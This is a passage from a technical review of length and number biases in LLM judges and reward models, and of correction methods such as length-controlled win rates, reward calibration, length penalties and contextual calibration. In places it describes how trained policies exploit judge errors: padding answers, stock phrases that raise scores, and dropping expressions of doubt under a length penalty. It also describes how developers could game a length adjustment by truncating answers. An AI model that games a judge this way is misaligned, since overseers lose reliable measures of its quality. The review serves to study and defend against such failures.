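The measure counts human choices as correct, even though people in this dataset also tended to favour length. Saito and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a judge in RLAIF is supposed to reproduce human feedback. A more serious problem is that noise in the labels can look like bias. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and people pick the worse answer 20% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with them on 90% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer but only 63% of those where they chose the shorter one, giving a measured bias of 0.27. The measure also ignores how much longer one answer is, so Saito and colleagues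 recommend plotting agreement against the length difference.

### Padded answers and truncated ones

Controlled tests avoid noisy labels by changing an answer's length in a known way. *BabelJudge* (2026) appends repeated sentences, which makes the answer longer and strictly worse. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier test that repeated items in lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 failed it more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 failed less than 10%.

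Repetition is easy to spot, so a judge that isn't swayed by it may still favor fluent padding. Soumik (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges*, a comparison of nine ways to reduce bias. Each of 50 pairs contained an answer and a rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash that added elaboration but no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the rewrites 178. The correct verdict was a tie, and the bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer, averaging 485 words, with a version cut to 182 words.

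| Judge | Bias, basic prompt | Bias, step-by-step reasoning | Bias, combined method | Chose complete answer over truncated one, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

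The combined method uses reasoning and a rubric, and presents the answers in both orders. With the basic prompt, three judges preferred the longer version, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the concise version. With only 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 is weak evidence of a real preference. The scores of +0.40 and +0.44 are much stronger evidence.

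All five judges usually rated the truncated answer as worse. A judge that only counted words would do the same, so this result is informative only alongside the padded pairs.

These results are a problem for any single length penalty. A deduction large enough to cancel Llama's bias would push Claude further towards short answers. It would also penalise completeness. The truncated pairs differ by about 300 words and the padded pairs by about 114, so a fixed deduction per word would lower a complete answer's score by more than two and a half times as much as a padded one's. Even a penalty fitted to one judge might need refitting when the prompt changes, since step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26.

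### Length and pointwise scores

Soumik's judges all made pairwise choices, and the evidence on pointwise scores is less alarming. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested their company's system for scoring students' answers about difficult situations at work or college. GPT-5-family models look for particular behaviours in each answer, and a regression fitted to human ratings turns the results into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers added text to 545 answers and scored them again:

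| Added text | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| A summary of the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |

Adding 42 words of summary made almost no difference to the score, while adding a 12-word stock phrase raised it by 0.17 points. This system rewards signs of the behaviours it scores rather than length itself. A judge that gives one overall score without such detailed criteria might behave differently.

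In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), a judge's scores correlated with length at no more than 0.15, and answers with the top score of 7 were shorter on average than those with a 6. This is encouraging but inconclusive, because a judge biased toward length could still produce a weak correlation if the longer answers were worse. Saito and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-4 favoured shorter summaries when judging faithfulness and coverage, mainly when it graded them one at a time.

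Reward models, which also score answers singly, can be biased toward longer answers or against them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). A model with no length bias would prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often. An older model based on DeBERTa preferred the concise correct answer no more often than chance, but usually preferred the verbose one. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

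### The length-adjusted win rate

One way to correct for length is to estimate what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been equally long. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, which with a fixed baseline can be written as

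$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{s}\right) + \psi_m d_x\right)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's general strength against the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length affects the prediction little more than a large one. The length-adjusted win rate is the average prediction over all prompts with $\Delta\ell$ set to zero.

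Suppose a model has $\theta_m = 0.2$ and $\phi_m = 0.8$, and its answer to a prompt with $d_x = 0$ is long enough to make the tanh term 0.5. The predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.6) = 0.65$. If both answers were the same length, it would be $\sigma(0.2) = 0.55$.

The adjustment made the benchmark harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

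The prediction at equal length is reliable only if the model has produced both long and short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the benchmark doesn't check this. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the regression must extrapolate to equal length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that changing only the length instructions could still move one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

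Developers could exploit the adjustment by truncating answers to prompts on which their model does badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues limit this by penalising large values of $\phi_m$. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* instead compares answers of similar length. The length-adjusted win rate also can't serve directly as a reward, because it describes a whole model and relies on terms fitted to particular models and prompts.

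### Subtracting the effect of length from each score

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the score of each answer instead. Their method needs only a set of answers with their lengths and rewards, and no human labels or retraining. It assumes that the observed reward $r$ is the true reward $r^*$ plus a term $b$ that depends only on the answer's length $\ell$:

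$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell)$$

For two answers with lengths $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, the average observed difference is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r_1 - r_2 \mid \ell_1, \ell_2] = \mathbb{E}[r^*_1 - r^*_2 \mid \ell_1, \ell_2] + b(\ell_1) - b(\ell_2)$$

If average true quality is the same at every length, the first term on the right is zero and only the difference in bias remains. The average reward at each length therefore equals the bias at that length plus a constant, which cancels when answers are compared.

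The simplest estimate of that average uses all the answers within a fixed distance of a given length. Locally weighted regression is more flexible. It takes the nearest third of the answers, fits a straight line to them and reads off the line's value at the length in question. Closer answers count for more, with weight

$$w = \left(1 - (d/D)^3\right)^3$$

where $d$ is an answer's distance from that length and $D$ is the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood. An answer halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.67. The procedure then repeats the fit, giving less weight to answers far from the fitted values so that outliers have less influence.

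Suppose rewards average 2.0 for answers of about 100 words and 3.5 for answers of about 300 words, and a reward model scores two answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Words | Reward | Average reward at that length | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.8 | 2.0 | +0.8 |
| B | 300 | 3.6 | 3.5 | +0.1 |

B was 0.8 points ahead before the correction, but A leads by 0.7 after it, because A's score is unusually high for a short answer and B's is about average for a long one. This correction can reverse the order of two answers, which an increasing function of the score cannot do.

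### When longer answers really are better

The correction rests on three assumptions, which are harder to defend for a task such as listing every document needed for a passport application. The most important is independence, which means that true quality has the same average at every length. Suppose the reward model is unbiased and each extra 100 words adds one point of real quality. The average reward then also rises by one point per 100 words, and the method subtracts the whole rise. On average, a thorough answer gets the same reward as a thin one.

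The method also assumes that there are enough scored answers near every length, a condition called sufficient density. Very short answers to the passport question might be rare, so the estimate for them would rest on a few examples. Finally, the method assumes that the bias changes gradually with length. If a reward model's scores dropped suddenly for answers beyond 500 words, local averaging would blur the drop.

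Density and smoothness can both hold on the passport task while independence fails. It would be impossible to detect this failure from the scores alone, because real quality and bias would produce the same curve.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that independence can fail, for example when every prompt asks for concise answers. They let the developer multiply the subtracted term by a constant. In the worked example, a constant of 0.5 removes 0.75 points of B's lead instead of 1.5, leaving B ahead by 0.05. Choosing the constant requires information from outside the scores about how much of the curve is bias.

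### Effects on benchmarks and trained models

Across 33 reward models, locally weighted regression raised the average RewardBench score by 2.9 points, and by 3.1 when combined with a length penalty. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. These gains probably overstate the benefit, because choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench and 90% on one of its harder subsets. The best constant on this benchmark was 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole estimated effect of length.

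The method can also correct a language-model judge. Huang and colleagues used the inverse of the sigmoid to convert GPT-4's pairwise probabilities into reward differences, then estimated how those differences varied with length. The resulting model ranking matched Chatbot Arena's about as well as the length-adjusted win rate did.

For training, they had a reward model score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts and paired the best with the worst. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on such pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. The table shows results with the original and the corrected rewards:

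| Policy and reward model | Adjusted win rate, original | Adjusted win rate, corrected | Characters per answer, original | Characters per answer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

The policies improved by 7 to 10 points and wrote shorter answers. Their scores on eight standard benchmarks, including mathematics and general knowledge, also fell less than those of policies trained on the original rewards. However, the win rate comes from a GPT-4 judge rather than from people. Where the two methods can be compared, a simple length penalty achieved most of the gain, with win rates of 48.4% for Llama with GRM and 67.5% for Gemma with FsfairX.

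When Fein and colleagues retested the correction, it worked less well. They fitted it to one set of prompts, then had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to new ones. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all the answers. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and all four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. On mathematics problems, the correction pushed the newer models the other way:

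| Reward model | Correlation with length within a question, before | After | Accuracy of chosen answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.015 | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | +0.030 | +0.146 | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.022 | +0.112 | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.005 | +0.134 | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −0.024 | +0.074 | 65.8% | 66.2% |

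The four newer models had almost no length preference within a question, and the correction introduced one, probably because the fitted curve mixes differences between questions with differences between answers. If hard questions get longer answers and lower rewards, the curve slopes downwards, and subtracting it gives longer answers a bonus on every question. Subtracting each question's average reward and length before fitting the curve would avoid this. It would not fix the independence problem, because the longer answers to a given question may still be the better ones.

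For GRPO and best-of-N selection, the correlation within each prompt is the one to check.

### Changing the prompt

Improving the judge prompt is the easiest remedy, but prompts that improve accuracy can make verbosity bias worse. Soumik's combined method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest figure in the comparison, but it also raised the model's bias towards longer answers from +0.24 to +0.36. The rubric may have contributed, because two of its five criteria were completeness and depth of reasoning, which a padded answer can appear to satisfy. Soumik found no strategy that consistently reduced the bias across judges.

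*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) suggests that the wording of the judge's prompt can greatly affect verbosity bias. With the ordinary prompt, padding one answer shifted 4% to 11% of outcomes in its favour, depending on which of five judges was used. The range was 0% to 2% with the most robust alternative prompt and 9% to 14% with the most vulnerable. A developer should therefore rerun the padded and truncated pairs after any change to the prompt.

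### Penalising length during training

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each word, token or character. The right amount depends on the reward model's scale. Huang and colleagues used 0.001 points per character, so 600 extra characters lower the reward by 0.6 points. That penalty is large if most rewards lie within a point of each other, but negligible if they are spread over a hundred points.

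A length penalty that shortens answers as intended can still harm other aspects of performance. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B using GRPO with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. At the highest setting, answers averaged 170 tokens instead of 204, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65). Multiple-choice accuracy did not change.

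Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues argue that blocking one route to a high reward pushes the policy towards others. Expressions of doubt add length, and reward models already tend to score them lower, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping them. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, but it shows why a developer should check accuracy and confidence as well as length.

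*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* discourages unnecessary length by rescaling rewards within each GRPO group instead of applying a fixed penalty. With this method, Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average answer grew by only 7 tokens.

### Separating length inside the reward model

Another approach trains the reward model to separate length from quality. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, which gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. Policy training uses only the quality head. *CoLD* (2025), in its survey of methods, describes a related design that trains one component to capture human intent and another to absorb the length bias.

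Removing everything associated with length can remove real quality too, as in the passport example. *CoLD* also describes a method that separates the two rewards and recombines them according to the prompt, so length can count where detail is useful.

Training rarely separates length from quality completely. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best of several debiased reward models still had a correlation of 0.468 between score and length, though some of that correlation may reflect quality. Policies trained against this model with PPO did not lose reasoning ability or knowledge.

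Fein and colleagues remove length from a finished reward model instead. They average the model's internal activations for verbose correct answers and for concise ones, and take the difference as a "length direction" $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to have length 1. They then remove that direction from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of each new answer before the model computes its reward:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

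In the best-of-64 test on mathematics problems, this method reduced the average absolute correlation with length within a question from 0.076 to 0.007. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, whereas Huang and colleagues' correction lowered it to 61.2%. The method requires access to the reward model's activations, so it cannot be used with judges that return only text. It also depends on suitable examples, and the researchers built a new length direction for the open-ended AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

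## Self-calibration: corrections drawn from the judge's own outputs

The length correction of Huang and colleagues needs no human labels. Other label-free corrections target number bias, a judge's tendency to produce certain numbers whatever it is scoring. Some of these also work without real answers. The developer measures this bias by giving the judge an empty input or asking it for random numbers, then adjusts the judge's scores to compensate.

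### Favoured scores

In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) had a model grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100 and found that it favoured multiples of 5. Across their datasets, models gave 65 more often than any other score.

Other judges' scores cluster at different points on the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models spread their scores for mathematical solutions over most of a 1–10 scale, while scores from two Qwen3 judges clustered near 10. In *PRAIB* (2026), human reviewers gave research papers a 3, 5 or 6 nearly two-thirds of the time and an 8 10.5% of the time, while Qwen gave an 8 about 44% of the time.

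Crowding can also occur in the middle of the scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment. The models tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to those that deserved a 5. The sample contained about 100 drawings at each score, so a shortage of very good or very bad ones can't fully explain the crowding. Adding 30 scored examples to GPT-5's prompt, five for each score, did not remove the crowding. An overall accuracy figure can hide the problem, since 92% of GPT-5's scores were within one point of the human score.

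Many identical scores don't prove number bias, since most of the answers might deserve that score. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using translations between seven pairs of languages, for which the human ratings had very different distributions. They tested four small open models before and after training to follow instructions. On a scale from 0 to 9, the trained versions' scores often clustered around 8, and the shape of their distributions changed little even when that of the human ratings did.

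The more the scores clustered, the less they agreed with human ratings (the correlation between clustering and agreement was −0.60). For English–German translations, training reduced Gemma's correlation with human ratings from 0.33 to 0.08. But most of the trained models still judged better than their untrained versions, whose more varied scores may have been partly random. Of the remedies Sato and colleagues tried, changing the score range worked best, though they had no rule for choosing a good range.

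A new range can also make scores worse, because a judge may keep favouring certain numbers when the scale changes. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on several scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum 79% of the time. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave 58.5% of the time. Converted to percentages, its most common score was 100 on the first scale and 80 on the second.

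Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer helped most when correctness was clear-cut. On mathematics problems, it cut the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed from the 0–5 scores by more than 10 percentage points from 65% to 3%. On open-ended chat prompts, the share fell only from 97% to 72%. Stronger judges' scores generally changed less between scales. Moving from a 0–5 scale to a 0.74–1.48 scale changed scores by more than 10 points in 13% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 99% for Llama-3.1-8B.

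Crowding produces ties. Using the expected score breaks many of these ties, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the judge assigns extra probability to the favoured number every time it scores an answer.

### Scoring in both directions

One correction is to have the judge give each score twice, once on the normal scale and once with the scale reversed, so that 1 means excellent. On a five-point scale, a reversed score $s$ converts back to $6 - s$. If an answer deserves $q$ and the judge's bias adds $d$ points to any number it gives, the normal score is $q + d$. The reversed score is $6 - q + d$, which converts back to $q - d$, so the average of the normal and converted scores is $q$.

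Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this on seven judges. They also repeated the normal prompt to see how often each judge's score changed when the prompt didn't. On summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when the prompt was repeated, but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Compared with repeating the prompt, reversing the scale reduced Gemma's consistency about four times as much as GPT-5.4's, a difference that the reversed-scale figures alone would not show.

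Averaging the two directions raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.003 to 0.040. Some of this gain probably comes from breaking ties.

Reversing the scale can't correct a preference for its middle. A 3 on a five-point scale is still a 3 after reversal, so a judge that overuses 3 will do so in both directions. Reversal is therefore a poor remedy for the clock-drawing judges.

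### Contextual and batch calibration

Contextual calibration works on the judge's probabilities instead of its written scores. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Calibrate Before Use* for GPT-3, which classified texts after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, near its end or common in ordinary text. When sorting texts into 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

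To measure this preference, they replaced the text with "N/A". A model with no preference between "positive" and "negative" should give each a probability of 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each option's probability by its probability on the empty input. Rescaled to sum to 1, the result is

$$\tilde p(s) = \frac{p(s)/p_{\text{empty}}(s)}{\sum_t p(t)/p_{\text{empty}}(t)}$$

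*Calibrate Before Use* corrects a model's label probabilities by dividing them by the probabilities the model gives for an input with no content, such as "N/A". With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 0.618 probability of being positive and 0.382 of being negative. Suppose it then gives a film review a 0.60 probability of being positive. Dividing gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "negative". Rescaling the two results to sum to 1 gives "positive" a corrected probability of 0.48, so the verdict changes to "negative". In the paper's tests, the method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

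Zhao and colleagues compare this correction to zeroing a scale before weighing something. They distinguish it from statistical calibration, which matches probabilities to accuracy. A judge that shows no preference on an empty input can still be badly overconfident on real answers.

When a judge answers only "yes" or "no", contextual calibration adds the same constant to the gap between the two logits for every answer being judged. This can move an answer across a threshold, but it never changes which of two answers scores higher. With three or more possible scores, calibration can change the order of the answers' expected scores, because its effect on each one depends on how the judge's probability is spread across the possible scores.

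Contextual calibration needs an input with no content, which is difficult to find for a judge. An answer of "N/A" deserves the lowest score, so calibrating on it can treat a correct judgment as bias. Suppose that on a five-point scale the judge puts 0.9 of its probability on 1 for "N/A" and 0.025 on each other score. For a bad answer, it puts 0.9 on 1 and 0.1 on 3, giving an expected score of 1.2. Contextual calibration changes those two probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, which raises the bad answer's expected score to 2.6.

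*Batch Calibration* (2023) reports a similar failure in a task that pairs a question with a sentence. When both were replaced with "N/A", the model leaned towards saying that the sentence answered the question, apparently because the two texts matched. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts and averages over several draws. The resulting input has realistic vocabulary but almost no meaning, so a judge could still reasonably score it as a terrible answer.

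Batch calibration avoids empty inputs by using a batch of real, unlabelled ones. For a judge, it would average the probability of each score over many answers and use that average as the estimate of the bias:

$$\bar p(s) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(s \mid x_i, y_i)$$

This works if the answers are evenly spread in quality. But if 70% of them deserve an 8 and the judge scores them correctly, the method will treat the frequent 8s as a bias and suppress them. Correcting for length has the same weakness. If a developer re-estimated the average as the policy improved, the correction would also hide some of the improvement.

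### Correcting with random numbers

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure number bias more directly. A request for a random number gives the judge no answer to assess, so a preference for one number over another can't be a judgment of quality. Their method has four steps.

1. **Ask for random numbers.** The researchers had ChatGPT write 100 versions of a request for a random integer in the score range, and kept the ten with the most predictable wording. They averaged the judge's probabilities for each number over these prompts to get $P_{\text{random}}(s)$. Using all 100 prompts made little difference. In the version that usually worked better, the scoring instructions came before the request, because a judge's favourite numbers can depend on the task.

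2. **Compare them with a uniform distribution.** With $n$ possible scores, each should have a probability of $U(s) = 1/n$. The correction is negative for numbers the judge produces too often and positive for those it neglects:

$$B(s) = \log U(s) - \log P_{\text{random}}(s)$$

3. **Add the correction to the raw values.** When the judge scores a real answer, its raw value $z_s$ for each score changes before the softmax:

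$$\tilde p(s) = \text{softmax}\big(z_s + \lambda B(s)\big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Adding $\lambda B(s)$ to the raw value has the same effect as multiplying the score's probability by $(U(s)/P_{\text{random}}(s))^\lambda$ and rescaling.

4. **Take the expected score** from the corrected probabilities.

This correction can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose the judge, when asked for a random number from 1 to 5, produces 5 with probability 0.4 and each other number with probability 0.15. A uniform distribution would give each number 0.2. At full strength ($\lambda = 1$), the correction multiplies the probability of a score of 5 by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and the probability of every other score by 0.2/0.15 = 1.33, before rescaling. For both answers below, the judge puts no probability on a score of 1.

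| Score | Multiplier | Answer A, before | Answer A, after | Answer B, before | Answer B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Expected score | | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

Answer A's score doesn't change, because the judge put probability only on 3 and 4, and the correction adjusts those two numbers equally. Answer B loses its lead because most of its probability was on the number the judge favours. B stays ahead until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.31, so the choice of $\lambda$ determines which answer wins. If B deserved a 5, the correction has made the ranking worse.

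Asato and colleagues tested the method with five open judges of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on four tasks. In two tasks, the judges rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) and the coherence of summaries (SummEval). In the other two, they rated how similar or how related two sentences were. The table gives averages over the five judges, with Spearman correlations multiplied by 100. The random-number results are for the version with task instructions.

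| Task | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, contextual calibration | Correlation, random numbers | Squared error, uncorrected | Squared error, contextual calibration | Squared error, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 13.0 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 1.75 | 1.87 | 1.69 |
| Summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 38.0 | 2.15 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| Similarity | 61.9 | 68.1 | 71.5 | 3.01 | 1.49 | 1.57 |
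| Relatedness | 56.3 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 2.86 | 0.97 | 1.21 |

On summaries, the method improved both measures and beat contextual calibration. But contextual calibration had the higher correlation on helpfulness and relatedness, so the evidence doesn't favour random numbers in every case.

The averages also depend heavily on one weak judge, Llama-3.1-8B. On sentence similarity, its correlation rose from 7 to 47, while Qwen's rose from 81.6 to 82.1 and Mistral's from 79.6 to 79.8. Llama also accounts for about two-thirds of the drop in squared error on summaries. A developer whose judge already works well should expect much less than the average gain.

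The random-number test can't detect a number preference that appears only when the judge is scoring a real answer. This happened on HelpSteer2, where most of the judges overused 3 when scoring answers from 0 to 4 but didn't favour it when asked for a random number. The correction therefore treated 3 as underused and raised its probability further.

The method isn't fully label-free either, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ using human ratings. For summaries, they tried ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0 on 320 rated examples and kept the best. When they extended the search to 10, the strength that looked best on the rated examples did not carry over to the test summaries, where the average correlation fell from 38.0 to 31.4 and Qwen's fell from 49 to 30. If a few hundred human ratings can lead to a bad choice of strength, choosing one without any ratings is even riskier.

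### A reference example scored by the judge

Researchers can also show a judge an example it has already scored, to give it a reference point for the next answer. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tried this with GPT-5.4 on RewardBench 2, where the judge scores four answers to each prompt from 1 to 10 and is right only if it scores the correct answer higher than the other three. GPT-5.4 first scored one answer to a different prompt, and the researchers put that prompt, answer and score into the instructions for scoring the four answers.

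Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 72.4% when the example was a correct answer and to 73.8% when it was an incorrect one. These gains are small, given a margin of error of about 2 points on each figure. Averaging eight scores per answer without any example raised accuracy to 81.5%, and adding the incorrect example raised it only to 81.7%. Lail and Markham conclude that such examples mostly reduce noise, which averaging already does.

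The judge supplied the example's score, but the researchers used outside information, the benchmark's labels, to determine whether the example was correct. They also used the benchmark's category labels, such as mathematics or safety, to pick an example of the same kind as the target. The category made little difference, since a correct example from a different category also gave 72.4%.

An example that the judge scored itself can't correct the judge's scale, because the score comes from that scale. If the judge gives an 8 to an answer that deserves a 6, and that answer is then used as an example in the prompt, the inflated 8 becomes a standard for later scores.

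### Training a model to score its own answers

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the scores another judge would give its answers. They argue in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* that the model can largely do this before training, so training only needs to bring the ability out. Their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, is small and has had no instruction training. It wrote an answer and then scored it from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scored the same answer on the same five qualities.

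Training alternated between two phases. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, the reward combined the answer's quality with the accuracy of the model's self-scores:

$$r = 0.7\,q + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

Here $q$ is GPT-5.4's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9, and MAE is the average gap between the self-scores and GPT-5.4's scores. An answer without properly formatted self-scores received −1. The second phase replaced the self-scores with GPT-5.4's scores and trained the model to reproduce them. The loss covered only the score tokens, so this phase did not directly train the model to change its answers.

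One test prompt asked what type of rifle an AK-47 is. The untrained model wrongly called it a bullpup, a design with the magazine behind the trigger. It rated its answer's correctness 8, while GPT-5.4 rated it 1. The average gap between the two models' ratings across all five qualities was 3.4 points, so the answer would have earned a reward of 0.40. The trained model described the rifle correctly and rated its answer's correctness 8, while GPT-5.4 rated it 9. The average gap was 0.8 points, so this answer would have earned 0.92.

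On held-out HelpSteer2 prompts, the squared term in the reward, which the researchers use to measure calibration, rose from 0.63 to 0.73. This means the average gap fell from roughly 1.8 points to 1.3. The improvement also held when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored the answers instead.

The untrained model's 0.63 is the main evidence that the ability existed before training, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what a constant guess would achieve. If GPT-5.4's scores were typically 1.5 points from 7, a model that always wrote 7 would get about 0.69. Zhang and colleagues compare the model with random guessing, which is easier to beat. The trained model's results are more convincing on this point, because its self-scores stayed accurate for answers that GPT-5.4 rated very low or very high, where a constant guess would fail.

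This training uses a lot of outside information. There were only 160 prompts, but the model wrote eight answers to each one in each of 15 rounds, so GPT-5.4 scored up to 19,200 answers. GPT-5.4 also received human-scored answers to the same prompt when they were available. When the model was trained only to reproduce GPT-5.4's scores, without reinforcement learning, the calibration measure still rose from 0.63 to 0.70. Most of the improvement can therefore come from copying another judge's scores, so the method is closer to a correction fitted to reference scores than to self-calibration.

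### The circularity objection

The objection to self-calibration is that a judge can't reveal its own mistakes. To set it out, it helps to split the judge's raw value for score $s$ into three parts:

$$z_s(x,y) = m_s(x,y) + a_s + e_s(x,y)$$

The term $m_s$ is what the answer's merits justify, $a_s$ is a constant bias toward the number $s$, and $e_s$ is an error caused by something in the answer, such as a confident tone or a false claim that the judge treats as true.

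An empty input or a request for random numbers contains no answer, so the judge's output can reveal at most $a_s$. It can't show, for example, whether the judge overrates confident answers.

The next premise is that scores for real answers don't separate merit from error. Suppose the judge gives a confidently worded answer an 8. The answer might deserve the 8, or it might deserve a 6 and have gained two points from its tone. The judge would produce the same probabilities either way, so any correction computed from those probabilities alone would make the same adjustment in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

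The last premise is that errors tied to content do the most harm in training, because the policy can exploit them. Self-calibration can therefore remove a preference for certain numbers but leaves the most harmful errors in place, and the judge's outputs can't show whether a correction has helped.

The second premise needs a qualification, because shuffling a rubric or padding an answer can expose some errors without human labels. But the developer has to know in advance that the change is irrelevant, and that knowledge comes from outside the judge. Such tests also work only for errors that someone has thought of, and reordering a rubric can't reveal a judge's factual errors.

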